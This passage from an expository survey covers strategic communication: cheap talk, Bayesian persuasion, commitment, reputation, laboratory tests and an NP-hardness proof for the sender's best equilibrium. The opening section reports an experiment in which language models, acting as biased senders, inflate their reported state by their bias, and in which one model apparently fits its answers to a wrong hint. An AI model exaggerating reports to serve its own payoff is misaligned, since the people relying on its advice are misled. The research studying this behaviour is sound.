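| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models typically added the bias to the state and reported the sum, rather than dividing the states into intervals. With a bias of 0.12 and a state of 0.3, the message would be 0.42. Adding the bias is the first step up from honesty in Crawford's sequence. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

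Some of the models could state the equilibrium when told how many intervals it had. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. Two other reasoning models did so less often, and the four models without extended reasoning never did. To check whether the models were working out the answer, the researchers also gave them a number that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the wrong number and stated a correct interval in 9 to 35 per cent of messages. GPT-5.5 almost never did, so it may have been fitting its answers to whatever number it was given.

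The models had little reason to be vague. The statistical procedure learned to subtract the bias from their reports, which left a sender with a bias of 0.12 an expected loss of 0.12², or 0.0144. Using the two equilibrium intervals would have raised that loss to about 0.050. The models' strategy is not part of a PBE, because a sender would exaggerate more to a receiver who always subtracted the bias. But the procedure estimated the meaning of messages from the sender's record, so a model that always exaggerated more would have gained nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how these models would advise a person or another language model that kept reading messages the same way when the models exaggerated.

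## 2011 to 2026: what a sender gains from commitment

The language models in the last experiment faced a receiver that adjusted to whatever rule they followed. A human adviser would be in a similar position if they had to choose a rule for sending messages before learning the state, show it to the receiver, and then follow it. Game theorists call the ability to bind oneself to such a rule *commitment*. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) made the game with commitment a standard alternative to cheap talk.

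Commitment removes one of the three conditions for a PBE, that the sender's message be optimal in every state. Before anyone knows the state, the sender picks the rule π with the highest expected payoff for the sender. In some states the sender may later wish to send a different message, but the rule is binding. The sender can't offer payments, and the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour.

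In the earlier example, the seller earns 1 on any sale and 40 per cent of products are good. No sale occurs in any PBE. With commitment, the seller can promise to call every good product and two-thirds of the bad ones "good". Buyers then hear "good" with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. When they hear it, their posterior probability that the product is good is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, just enough for them to buy. The seller earns 0.8 on average, twice as much as from complete honesty. Buyers get 0, the same as without any advice.

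In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its result. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that produces the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, despite knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor wanted convictions.

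### Splitting the prior

The receiver's posteriors must average to the prior. The converse is also true: for any set of posteriors that average to the prior, some rule produces them. If the sender wants message m to occur with probability τ(m) and to lead to the posterior p(ω | m), the rule is

π(m | ω) = p(ω | m) τ(m) / μ(ω).

The seller above wants a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.8 and a posterior of 0 otherwise. By the formula, the seller says "good" with probability 0.5 × 0.8/0.4 = 1 when the product is good and 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 2/3 when it is bad.

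Forges traces this result, the splitting lemma, to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games in the 1960s. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that this work implicitly allows for commitment by focusing on Nash equilibrium. Forges disputes this because the informed player in a repeated game already knows the state and must be willing to send each message.

The sender must now choose the best split. Let v(p) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief p and responds optimally. The sender's expected payoff from a split is the average of v over its posteriors. The highest such average equals the concave envelope of v at the prior, where the concave envelope is the lowest concave function that is nowhere below v. With two states, we can draw it by stretching a string tightly over the graph of v. The seller's v is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from there on, so the string rises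 in a straight line from height 0 at belief 0 to height 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat. At the prior of 0.4, its height is 0.8, which is the seller's highest expected payoff.

The sender does best to reveal nothing if v is concave and everything if v is convex. In Crawford and Sobel's uniform-quadratic example, v is convex. The sender's expected loss always exceeds the receiver's by b², so a committed sender wants the receiver to know the state exactly. With a bias of 1/20, commitment benefits both players, reducing the sender's loss from 0.0184 in the finest equilibrium to 0.0025 and the receiver's from 0.0159 to zero.

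### An example with four actions

Babichenko and colleagues give an example in which commitment, cheap talk and babbling are worth different amounts to the sender. States 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the receiver has four actions. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

| State | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 3, −5 |
| 1 | 3, −5 | −2, −2 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |

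Let p be the receiver's probability for state 1. The receiver's expected payoffs from the four actions are 3 − 8p, 2 − 4p, 4p − 2 and 8p − 5. So a₁ is best for p up to 1/4, a₂ from 1/4 to 1/2, a₃ from 1/2 to 3/4, and a₄ above 3/4. Roughly, the sender wants the receiver to lean towards the true state without being sure of it.

Under babbling, p stays at 1/2. The receiver chooses a₂ or a₃, and either gives the sender an average of 0.

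With commitment, the sender can split the prior into posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 by naming the true state with probability 3/4 and the other state with probability 1/4. After "0" the receiver is indifferent between a₁ and a₂ and chooses a₂, the one the sender prefers at that belief. After "1" the receiver chooses a₃ for the same reason. The sender gets 2 with probability 3/4 and −2 with probability 1/4, which averages to 1. This is the height of the concave envelope at the prior, so no rule gives the sender a higher average.

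Without commitment, this arrangement is not an equilibrium. In state 0, saying "0" gives the sender 2 and saying "1" gives −2, so the sender would always tell the truth. But a receiver who expected the truth would respond to "0" with a₁, which gives the sender −1 in state 0, and to "1" with a₄, which gives 3. The sender would then always lie.

The receiver can stop this cycle by choosing at random. Suppose the sender still names the true state three times in four, but the receiver chooses by a fair coin toss, between a₁ and a₂ after "0" and between a₃ and a₄ after "1". The sender's expected payoffs are as follows.

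| State | Sender says "0" | Sender says "1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½ | ½ × (−2) + ½ × 3 = ½ |
| 1 | ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = ½ | ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = ½ |

The sender is indifferent between the messages in both states, so is willing to send each one with the required probability. The receiver is indifferent between the two actions after each message, so is willing to toss the coin. This is a PBE, and it gives the sender a payoff of 1/2.

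No PBE gives the sender more. If the sender used some message only in state 0, the receiver would respond with a₁. That action gives the sender 3 in state 1, the most possible there, so the sender would use the message in state 1 as well. The same argument, with a₄ as the response, rules out a message used only in state 1. Every message must therefore occur in both states, so the sender must be indifferent between messages in both. When messages carry information, some posteriors are below 1/2 and others above it, and only the coin tosses with even odds then make the sender indifferent.

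The sender follows the same rule in this PBE as with commitment, and the receiver's payoff is 1 in both cases. The sender gets half as much only because the receiver must sometimes choose the action the sender likes less. A mediator could restore the sender's payoff to 1 by recommending a₂ after a report of 0 and a₃ after a report of 1, and switching the two recommendations one time in four. An honest report then gives the sender 1 and a false one gives −1.

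### A sender who does not care about the state

Many senders want the same thing whatever the facts are. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) found what such a sender can achieve in a PBE. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, one of which is good. Each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if it is good with probability at least 3/4, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The think tank gets 2 from the second reform, 1 from the first and 0 from the status quo.

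Let p be the probability that the first reform is the good one. Then v(p) is 2 for p up to 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 1 from 3/4 upwards. At the prior of 1/2, babbling gives the think tank 0.

In a PBE, all messages in use must be worth the same to a sender who doesn't care about the state, since otherwise the sender would never use the worse ones. Lipnowski and Ravid proved that a payoff s, if at least as high as under babbling, is possible in a PBE exactly when some split makes every posterior worth at least s. The posteriors in this split can have unequal values because, if a message is worth more than s, the sender can make it less informative. This moves the posterior towards the prior until the receiver is willing to respond in a way worth exactly s.

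For the think tank, full disclosure leads to posteriors worth 2 and 1, so a payoff of 1 is possible. The think tank can get this payoff by recommending the second reform whenever it is good and one time in three when it is not. After this recommendation, p is 1/4, and the lawmaker chooses the second reform or the status quo with equal probability, which is worth 1 on average. After the other recommendation, the lawmaker knows that the first reform is good and passes it, which is also worth 1. The think tank can't get more than 1, because every split contains a posterior of 1/2 or more, and none of those is worth more than 1.

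The best PBE payoff is therefore the quasi-concave envelope of v, evaluated at the prior. A function is quasi-concave if its value between two points is never below the lower of its values at those points. The envelope is the lowest quasi-concave function on or above v. With two states, we can draw it by filling each dip in the graph up to the lower of the two peaks around it, whereas the concave envelope joins the peaks with a sloping line. In this example, filling the dip raises the graph to 1 between 1/4 and 3/4.

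With commitment, the think tank can get 5/3. It splits the prior into 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, which makes the first reform's supporters certain and gives a payoff of 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3. Splitting the prior equally into 1/4 and 3/4 would give only (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. The think tank again uses the same rule as in the best PBE, so the whole difference of 2/3 in payoff comes from the lawmaker's coin toss.

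Lipnowski and Ravid showed that with finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, a sender who doesn't care about the state either gets the best possible outcome from cheap talk or strictly gains from commitment. In *A belief-based approach to signaling*, Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2025) extended the geometric method to costly messages and to senders who care about the state. The conditions on each split are then more complicated, because the sender's incentive constraints must hold separately in each state.

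### When commitment adds nothing

The seller who loses 0.5 on a bad sale doesn't need commitment, because the best rule for this seller is complete honesty, which is already a PBE. Kamenica and Lin (2024) proved a general version of this in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. With finitely many states and actions, for almost all payoffs, commitment has value if and only if the committed sender does strictly better by randomising (sending different messages in the same state).

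One direction has a short proof. Suppose some best rule assigns a single message to each state. For almost all payoffs, the receiver then strictly prefers one action after each message. If the sender preferred another of the rule's messages in some state, the rule could send that message in that state with a tiny probability. The receiver's preferences are strict, so the receiver's actions wouldn't change and the sender would gain, which contradicts the assumption that the original rule was best. The sender therefore prefers no other message in use in any state, as equilibrium without commitment requires.

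The argument requires finitely many actions. In the uniform-quadratic example, the best rule is full disclosure, which involves no randomising, but commitment is still valuable. The receiver can choose any number, so even a tiny chance of exaggeration changes the response.

Kamenica and Lin also calculated how often commitment is worthless if we draw the players' payoffs uniformly at random. With n actions, the share of such games is at least 1/nⁿ, and it approaches this minimum as the number of states grows. The minimum is 1/4 with two actions, 1/27 with three and 1/256 with four.

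### What randomising costs

In the four-action example, both players would get 2 if the receiver chose a₂ in state 0 and a₃ in state 1. The best PBE gives the sender 1/2 and the receiver 1, and commitment gives each player 1. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) showed that such inefficiency is typical. An outcome is efficient if no other way of assigning actions to states would make one player better off without making the other worse off. For almost all payoffs, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient only if each state leads to a single action with certainty.

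A player who randomises must be indifferent between the options. If the other player is not indifferent, shifting the odds towards the option that player prefers helps them without hurting the player who randomises. Only a coincidence in the payoffs would make both indifferent.

The result is stronger for senders who don't care about the state. If their payoffs differ across actions and each action is the receiver's best response to some belief, a cheap-talk outcome is efficient exactly when the receiver always takes the sender's favourite action. Cheap talk that changes what the receiver does is therefore always inefficient. In the think-tank example, the lawmaker sometimes keeps the status quo when the second reform is good, although both the lawmaker and the think tank would prefer the reform.

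The efficiency benchmark is demanding because it includes outcomes that no conversation could produce, so the players may have no way to avoid inefficiency. An outcome can also be certain and still inefficient. When the seller earns on any sale and 40 per cent of products are good, the buyer never buys, although the sale of a good product would benefit both.

### Can senders really commit?

Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that commitment is a strong assumption, but list settings where it is reasonable. For example, American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant, medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, and schools adopt grading policies. Where the sender cannot commit, the commitment payoff is still an upper limit on what the sender can get from any form of communication.

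Commitment may also be partial. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, studied a sender who commissions a report but can influence it with some probability. They found that more influence can help the receiver, and that the sender's payoff can drop abruptly. For example, take the seller who earns on any sale. Suppose the announced rule generates the report with probability ρ, and otherwise the seller writes it and always says "good". As long as ρ is at least 1/3, the seller can offset this by announcing a stricter rule, and still earns 0.8. At exactly 1/3, the announced rule has to be completely honest. Below 1/3, no rule can make "good" convincing, and sales fall to zero.

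#### Observing only the totals

Outsiders often can't check how a school grades each student, but they can see how many A's it gives. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) calls a sender's rule for choosing messages credible if the sender can't gain by secretly changing it while keeping the frequency of each message the same.

Lin and Liu describe a dealer with 30 per cent good cars, who gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. With full commitment, the dealer would pass all the good cars and three in seven of the bad ones. Sixty per cent of the cars would then pass, and buyers would be just willing to buy them. But the dealer could secretly fail every good car and pass the same number of bad ones in their place, which would keep the good cars without changing the pass rate. Lin and Liu show that no credible rule leads to any sales, because the dealer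 would always swap good cars that pass for bad cars that fail.

A school that gains 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one has no such temptation. Swapping a strong student for a weak one would reduce its payoff, so its best rule under full commitment is credible. If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, swaps don't affect it and every rule is credible. The seller who earns 1 on any sale could therefore earn 0.8 if buyers could confirm that exactly 80 per cent of products are called "good". The quotas in repeated cheap talk also rely on checking how often each message is sent.

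#### Reputation

A sender who expects to give advice for many years has a reason to protect their credibility. *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016) examines how far reputation can replace commitment. In its example, a firm seeks permission for a new project from each of a series of mayors. One project in three is good, and a mayor approves only if the project is good with probability at least one half. The firm gets 1 from each approval. Its average payoff is 0 under babbling, 1/3 if it is honest, and 2/3 if it can commit to recommending every good project and half of the bad ones.

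If later mayors can see whether past recommendations were true, the threat of babbling forever after a lie keeps a patient firm honest. But however patient the firm is, its average payoff can't exceed 1/3. To do better, it would have to recommend some bad projects and not others, so it would have to be indifferent between recommending a bad project and not recommending it. Later mayors must therefore punish each bad recommendation by enough to cancel the gain from it. The firm then does no better than if it happened never to recommend a bad project, which would give it at most 1/3.

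More generally, Best and Quigley find that reputation can deliver the full commitment payoff only if the best rule assigns a single message to each state. Kamenica and Lin found that commitment usually adds nothing in a single conversation when the best rule is of this kind. Reputation can still help the sender when there are many possible actions, or when the sender settles for honesty instead of the best rule.

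Best and Quigley also propose a remedy. Before reporting, the firm looks at a coin under a cup, and after the mayor's decision it lifts the cup for everyone to see. The firm recommends a bad project only if the coin shows heads. The mayor doesn't know how the coin landed, so a recommendation still leaves the probability of a good project at one half. Later mayors can check whether the firm followed its rule, and don't have to punish it for lies that the rule allowed. A sufficiently patient firm then averages 2/3.

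### Commitment in the laboratory

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (2019), Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested whether people use commitment. The sender wanted the receiver to guess that the state was high, and the receiver wanted to guess correctly. The sender first announced a rule, then learned the state and could secretly revise the rule. The message came from the announced rule with probability ρ and from the revised rule otherwise. The game is cheap talk when ρ is 0 and Bayesian persuasion when ρ is 1. In some sessions senders could lie, and in others they could only tell the truth or withhold it.

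In theory, more commitment should make messages more informative when senders can lie, because cheap talk would convey nothing here. When senders can't lie, more commitment should make messages less informative, because unravelling would otherwise reveal everything. At full commitment, messages should be equally informative under both conditions.

Both predicted effects appeared. Senders who could lie revealed much more in their announced rules than in their revisions, while senders who could not lie revealed more in their revisions. Receivers also relied more on the announced rule when it was more likely to apply. The theory also predicts that, at full commitment, messages are equally informative whether or not senders can lie, but they were more informative when senders could not lie.

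Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to a group of senders who behaved as if they had no commitment power. These senders always claimed that the state was high when they could lie, which conveyed nothing, and proved every high state when they could not, which revealed everything. A dislike of lying can't explain the gap, because it would make messages more informative when lying is possible, and these senders revealed too little in that case. Fréchette and colleagues reproduced a considerable part of the gap by simulating the game with senders' typical strategies and occasional mistakes by the players.

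## 2023 to 2024: the proof that good equilibria are hard to find

In the example with four actions, a short argument was enough to find the sender's best equilibrium. Babichenko and colleagues, who devised the example, asked how quickly a computer could find the sender's best equilibrium for any finite number of states and actions. Their answer, first posted in November 2023 and revised in September 2024, is that no fast method works for every such game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

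### What "hard" means

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size of the problem. The size of a cheap-talk game is roughly the number of states times the number of actions, since each combination needs a payoff for each player. A method is fast, or runs in polynomial time, if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the size. If that power is the cube, doubling the size multiplies the time by at most about eight. A method that tries every combination of yes-or-no choices is much slower on large problems, because each extra choice doubles the time.

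Many problems have no known fast way to find an answer, but a proposed answer is quick to check. In an example from *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), a sender chooses which of N facts to report, to make the receiver as confident as possible that some event is true. With 50 facts, there are more than a quadrillion possible reports. But if someone claims that a particular report raises the receiver's belief to 0.9, anyone can check by calculating one posterior. That report is a certificate, which is evidence that makes a "yes" answer easy to verify.

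A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. A problem that is both NP-hard and in NP, such as the problem of choosing facts, is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, is unproved.

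To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers usually give a reduction, which is a fast procedure for translating every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one. The known problem is often 3SAT. It concerns formulas such as

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃).

Each variable is either true or false. Each bracket is a clause with three terms, and a clause holds if at least one of its terms is true. The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause hold. Here, making x₁ true, x₂ false and x₃ true works. For long formulas, every known method takes exponentially many steps in the worst case.

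Even getting close to the largest possible number of satisfied clauses is hard, although some other hard problems are easy to approximate. If we choose truth values by tossing coins, each clause fails only when all three of its terms are false, so on average 7/8 of the clauses hold. *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* cites Johan Håstad's 1997 result that guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies the whole formula.

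### Finding any equilibrium and finding a good one

Finding a single Nash equilibrium is already hard in ordinary two-player games. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that the problem is hard for games with four or more players, and Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved the same for two players in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007). The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method.

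Finding an equilibrium is much easier in cheap talk, because babbling is always one. A computer only has to calculate the receiver's expected payoff from each action under the prior and pick the action with the highest payoff.

One equilibrium may be a poor guide to a game that has several. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, point out that different equilibria can give the players vastly different payoffs. If players follow different equilibria, their combined strategies may also not form an equilibrium. A convention of choosing the best equilibrium by some agreed measure would reduce that risk, but only if the players can find that equilibrium.

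Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that questions about the best Nash equilibrium are NP-hard. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002) strengthened many of their results with a single reduction, which turns a formula with v variables into a two-player game. Each player chooses a term, a variable, a clause or a fallback move. If an assignment satisfies the formula, there is an equilibrium in which both players choose at random among the v terms that the assignment makes true, and each gets 1. The only other equilibria come from other satisfying assignments or have both players choosing the fallback, in which case each gets 0. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the fallback equilibrium is the only one.

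The option of naming a clause rules out assignments that violate any clause. A player who names a clause gets 2 if the other player's term is not in it, and 2 − v if it is. When the assignment satisfies the clause, the other player names one of its terms with probability at least 1/v, so naming the clause gives an expected payoff of at most 2 − v × 1/v = 1. When the assignment violates the clause, naming it gives 2, so the players abandon the assignment. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives player 1 a given payoff, or even whether the game has more than one equilibrium.

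In *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, Barman and Ligett (2015) proved a result that more closely parallels cheap talk. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws all players' actions from a joint distribution, and no player would gain by ignoring the mediator and taking a fixed action instead. Computers can find such an equilibrium quickly, but in games with many players and a short description, finding one with a higher total payoff than the worst is NP-hard.

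Babichenko and colleagues could not adapt the earlier proofs about Nash equilibria. In most of those proofs, the difficulty is choosing which actions the players should use, and the players can leave out the rest. Conitzer and Sandholm's players, for instance, never name a false term. A sender can't leave out any state. Nature draws each state with its prior probability and the sender has to send some message in each, so the messages must divide up the whole prior.

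### The theorems

Scale both players' payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1. Babichenko and colleagues proved that:

- It is NP-hard to find a PBE whose payoff for the sender is within 1/113,792 of the highest that any PBE gives. It is also NP-hard to guarantee the sender more than some fixed fraction of that highest payoff.
- The same is true, for some constant, of the sum of the two players' payoffs. If we shrink the receiver's payoffs enough, they hardly affect the sum, but the receiver's choices stay the same.
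- It is NP-complete to decide whether any PBE gives the sender more than babbling does.

They also state the third result for the receiver, though their proof of that version has a gap, which comes up below.

### Why n states need only n messages

Babichenko and colleagues show that, with n states, the sender never needs more than n messages to get the best payoff. An equilibrium with that payoff can therefore be written down without taking too long. Kamenica and Lin credit the bound to a 1990 paper by Steven Matthews.

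In any PBE with more than n messages, the posteriors after these messages average to the prior. A posterior over n states is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. By Carathéodory's theorem, an average of points in such a space is also an average of at most n of them. We can therefore keep at most n of the messages and adjust how often the sender uses them so that the posteriors still average to the prior. For example, if there are two states, the prior is 0.5, and three messages lead to posteriors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the sender can drop the middle message and use the other two equally often.

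The result is still a PBE. Each remaining message leads to the same posterior as before, so the receiver's response is still optimal. In each state, the sender uses only messages it already used in that state, all of which were optimal, so its payoff there stays the same. The receiver's payoff may change, and preserving that too can take one more message, for a total of n + 1.

The bound puts these problems in NP. To prove that some PBE gives the sender at least a certain payoff, it is enough to write down such a PBE with at most n messages. A computer can then quickly check that it is a PBE and add up the payoffs.

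### Turning a formula into a game

The NP-hardness proof starts from a variant of 3SAT that Babichenko and colleagues call Max-Var-3SAT. The aim is to give values to as many variables as possible without contradicting a clause, and some variables may be left without a value. An assignment contradicts a clause only if all three of the clause's variables have values and all three terms are false. If every variable can be given a value without contradicting a clause, the formula is satisfiable.

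The reduction applies when every variable appears in the same number of clauses, d, and d is at most 6. In the formula above, each of the three variables appears in both clauses, so d is 2. A and B denote the two clauses, and ¬x₁ means "not x₁".

The game has seven equally likely states for each clause. One is the clause itself. The other six are its three variables and their negations, whichever of them the clause actually contains. The example therefore has 14 states:

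- Clause states: A and B.
- Variable states for A: x₁A, ¬x₁A, x₂A, ¬x₂A, x₃A and ¬x₃A.
- Variable states for B: x₁B, ¬x₁B, x₂B, ¬x₂B, x₃B and ¬x₃B.

#### Pools

The reduction singles out certain posteriors, called pools. In each pool, the receiver knows that the state is in some group and considers every state in it equally likely.

| Kind of pool | Example | Number of pools | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
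| Variable pool | x₁A, x₁B | 6 | 1 |
| Clause pool | A, x₁A, ¬x₂A, x₃A | 14 | 0 |
| Single-state pool | x₁A | 12 | 0 |

A variable pool contains all the copies of one variable, or all those of its negation. A clause pool contains a clause state and one state for each of the clause's three variables, where the variable states describe an assignment that satisfies the clause. Seven of the eight possible assignments satisfy it. Clause A fails only when all three variables are false, so A, ¬x₁A, ¬x₂A and ¬x₃A do not form a pool. Each variable state is also a pool on its own, but clause states are not.

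The sender gets the payoff in the table only if the true state is in the pool and the receiver takes the pool's action. Otherwise, the sender gets −7. The sender wants to put as many states as possible into variable pools, but each clause state needs three variable states in its pool.

#### The receiver's actions

For this to work, the receiver must be willing to take a pool's action at that posterior and no other. Let p(ω) be the probability of state ω in pool p. The pool's action, a_p, gives the receiver a payoff of 2p(ω) − Σ_ω′ p(ω′)² in state ω. For a variable pool in the example, this is 1/2 in the pool's two states and −1/2 elsewhere. The corresponding payoffs are 1/4 and −1/4 for a clause pool, and 1 and −1 for a single-state pool.

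At any pool, the pool's own action has a higher expected payoff than any other pool's action. For instance, if the receiver considers x₁A and x₁B equally likely, the action for that variable pool has an expected payoff of 1/2, while the action for x₁A alone and the action for a clause pool containing x₁A both have an expected payoff of 0.

But the action would still be attractive at nearby posteriors, such as 0.6 for x₁A and 0.4 for x₁B. The reduction therefore gives each pool one further action for each state. Its payoff is that of a_p plus a small side bet on that state, at the odds the pool implies. In the example, a bet on state ω wins (1 − p(ω))/8 if ω is the true state and loses p(ω)/8 otherwise.

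If the receiver's posterior equals the pool, every side bet is fair, so the receiver is willing to take a_p. At any other posterior, at least one state is more likely than in the pool, and a bet on that state has a positive expected value. At a posterior of 0.6 and 0.4, betting on x₁A adds 0.1/8 = 0.0125 to the receiver's expected payoff, so the receiver no longer chooses a_p. The bets are too small to make another pool's actions better than a_p when the posterior equals the pool. Every action with a side bet gives the sender −7.

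The example has 480 actions, 15 for each of 32 pools. This is a lot for a formula with two clauses, but the number of actions grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, as a reduction requires.

### The best equilibrium in the example

The assignment with x₁ true, x₂ false and x₃ true gives a PBE. The sender forms variable pools from the terms that this assignment makes false, which leaves the true ones available for the clauses. There are five messages, one for each pool:

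- ¬x₁A and ¬x₁B
- x₂A and x₂B
- ¬x₃A and ¬x₃B
- A, x₁A, ¬x₂A and x₃A
- B, x₁B, ¬x₂B and x₃B

The last two are valid clause pools because the assignment satisfies both clauses. After each message, the receiver's posterior equals the pool, and the receiver takes the pool's action. The sender gets 1 in the six states of the first three pools and 0 in the other eight. In every state, switching to another message would give the sender −7, because no other pool in use contains that state. This is therefore a PBE, and the sender's expected payoff is 6/14 = 3/7.

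Suppose instead that the sender starts from the assignment in which every variable is false. The variable pools then contain all the copies of x₁, x₂ and x₃. Clause B can still join ¬x₁B, ¬x₂B and ¬x₃B, but clause A cannot form the corresponding pool because x₁A is already pooled with x₁B, so the sender gets −7 in state A. This is a PBE with an expected payoff of (6 − 7)/14 = −1/14. The sender would do better to leave x₁ without a value, which breaks up that pool and lets x₁A join A, ¬x₂A and ¬x₃A. The sender then loses 1 in each of two states and gains 7 in state A.

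| Equilibrium in the 14-state game | States worth 1 | States worth 0 | States worth −7 | Sender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0 | 0 | 14 | −7 |
| Complete honesty | 0 | 12 | 2 | −1 |
| All three variables false | 6 | 7 | 1 | −1/14 |
| x₂ and x₃ false, x₁ without a value | 4 | 10 | 0 | 2/7 |
| x₁ true, x₂ false, x₃ true | 6 | 8 | 0 | 3/7 |

In general, suppose there are r clauses and we can give values to k variables without contradicting any clause. The same construction puts kd of the 7r states into variable pools, so the sender's expected payoff is kd/(7r).

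### Why no equilibrium does better

The proof also has to rule out every other PBE, including those in which the players randomize. In any state, the sender gets a positive expected payoff only from a variable pool that contains that state, and only if the receiver takes the pool's action with probability above 7/8, because the alternatives give the sender −7. Babichenko and colleagues call such a pool attractive. In every state of an attractive pool, the sender always sends the pool's message, since no other message gives a positive payoff, so those states are unavailable for a clause pool.

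The attractive pools therefore describe an assignment. If the pool for ¬x₁ is attractive, x₁ is true, and if the pool for x₁ is attractive, x₁ is false. This could go wrong in two ways, but neither can happen in the sender's best equilibrium:

- The pools for x₁ and ¬x₁ could both be attractive. Clauses containing x₁ would then have no state for that variable to join, and the sender would get −7 in each of their clause states. Breaking up both pools costs at most 2d for each such variable. It gains 7 for each affected clause, and there are at least d/3 of those per variable, because a clause has only three variables. The gain of 7d/3 exceeds the cost.
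- The assignment could contradict a clause, as in the third row of the table. Breaking up one variable pool then costs at most d, which is no more than 6, and gains 7.

In the sender's best equilibrium, the attractive pools thus give values to some variables without contradicting any clause. If k is now the largest number of variables that can be given values this way, then at most kd states are worth up to 1 each and the rest are worth at most 0, so the sender's payoff is at most kd/(7r). The construction above achieves this payoff, so anyone who could calculate the sender's best PBE payoff could also solve Max-Var-3SAT.

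### From exact payoffs to approximate ones

The figure of 1/113,792 comes from the difficulty of approximating 3SAT. Berman, Karpinski and Scott (2003), in *Approximation Hardness of Short Symmetric Instances of MAX-3SAT*, studied formulas in which each variable appears four times, twice as itself and twice negated. Babichenko and colleagues use their result in this form: it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which almost all clauses can hold at once from those in which barely more than 1,015 of every 1,016 can.

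The next step is to count variables instead of clauses. If an assignment violates a few clauses, removing the value of one variable in each violated clause leaves no contradictions. Conversely, a variable without a value affects only four clauses, so if nearly all the variables have values, nearly all the clauses hold. It is therefore NP-hard to tell whether we can give values without contradiction to at least 3,047.6/3,048 of the variables or to fewer than 3,047.1/3,048.

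These shares differ by 0.5/3,048. With d = 4, the number of variables is 3/4 of the number of clauses, so kd/(7r) is 3/7 of the share of variables with values. Rescaling the sender's payoffs from [−7, 1] to [0, 1] divides differences by 8, so the payoffs differ by 0.5/3,048 × 3/56 = 1/113,792.

This number is less than 0.001 per cent of the sender's payoff range, so the theorem does not rule out a fast method that always gets within 1 per cent of that range. Babichenko and colleagues did not try to find the largest constant for which the problem is hard, and they call this a difficult open question. They also leave open whether some method is only slightly slower than polynomial.

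#### Beating babbling

In the game above, babbling gives the sender −7, so it is easy to beat. To make it harder to beat, Babichenko and colleagues add an action that the receiver is willing to take only when the posterior equals the prior. This action gives the sender the same payoff, α, in every state, so the sender can get α from babbling. They set α at the lower of two payoff levels that are hard to tell apart. In the example, α could be 2/7, and the sender could then beat babbling only with an assignment that gives every variable a value.

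Adding the action does not create a better equilibrium of some other kind. If a message leaves the posterior at the prior, the sender must use it in every state, so no other message can give the sender a higher payoff in any state. This message gives the sender at most α, so the sender's expected payoff is at most α.

The proof for the receiver uses the same games. It shows that the receiver does better than babbling in the sender's good equilibrium, when that equilibrium exists. But it would also have to show that the receiver cannot do better than babbling when the good equilibrium does not exist. This is false in these games, because complete honesty is always an equilibrium, as in the second row of the table, and gives the receiver more than babbling whatever the formula. The reduction therefore does not establish that the receiver's problem is NP-hard, though the bound of n + 1 messages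 puts the problem in NP. Babichenko and colleagues also leave open how hard it is to approximate the receiver's highest payoff.

### Why commitment makes the problem easy

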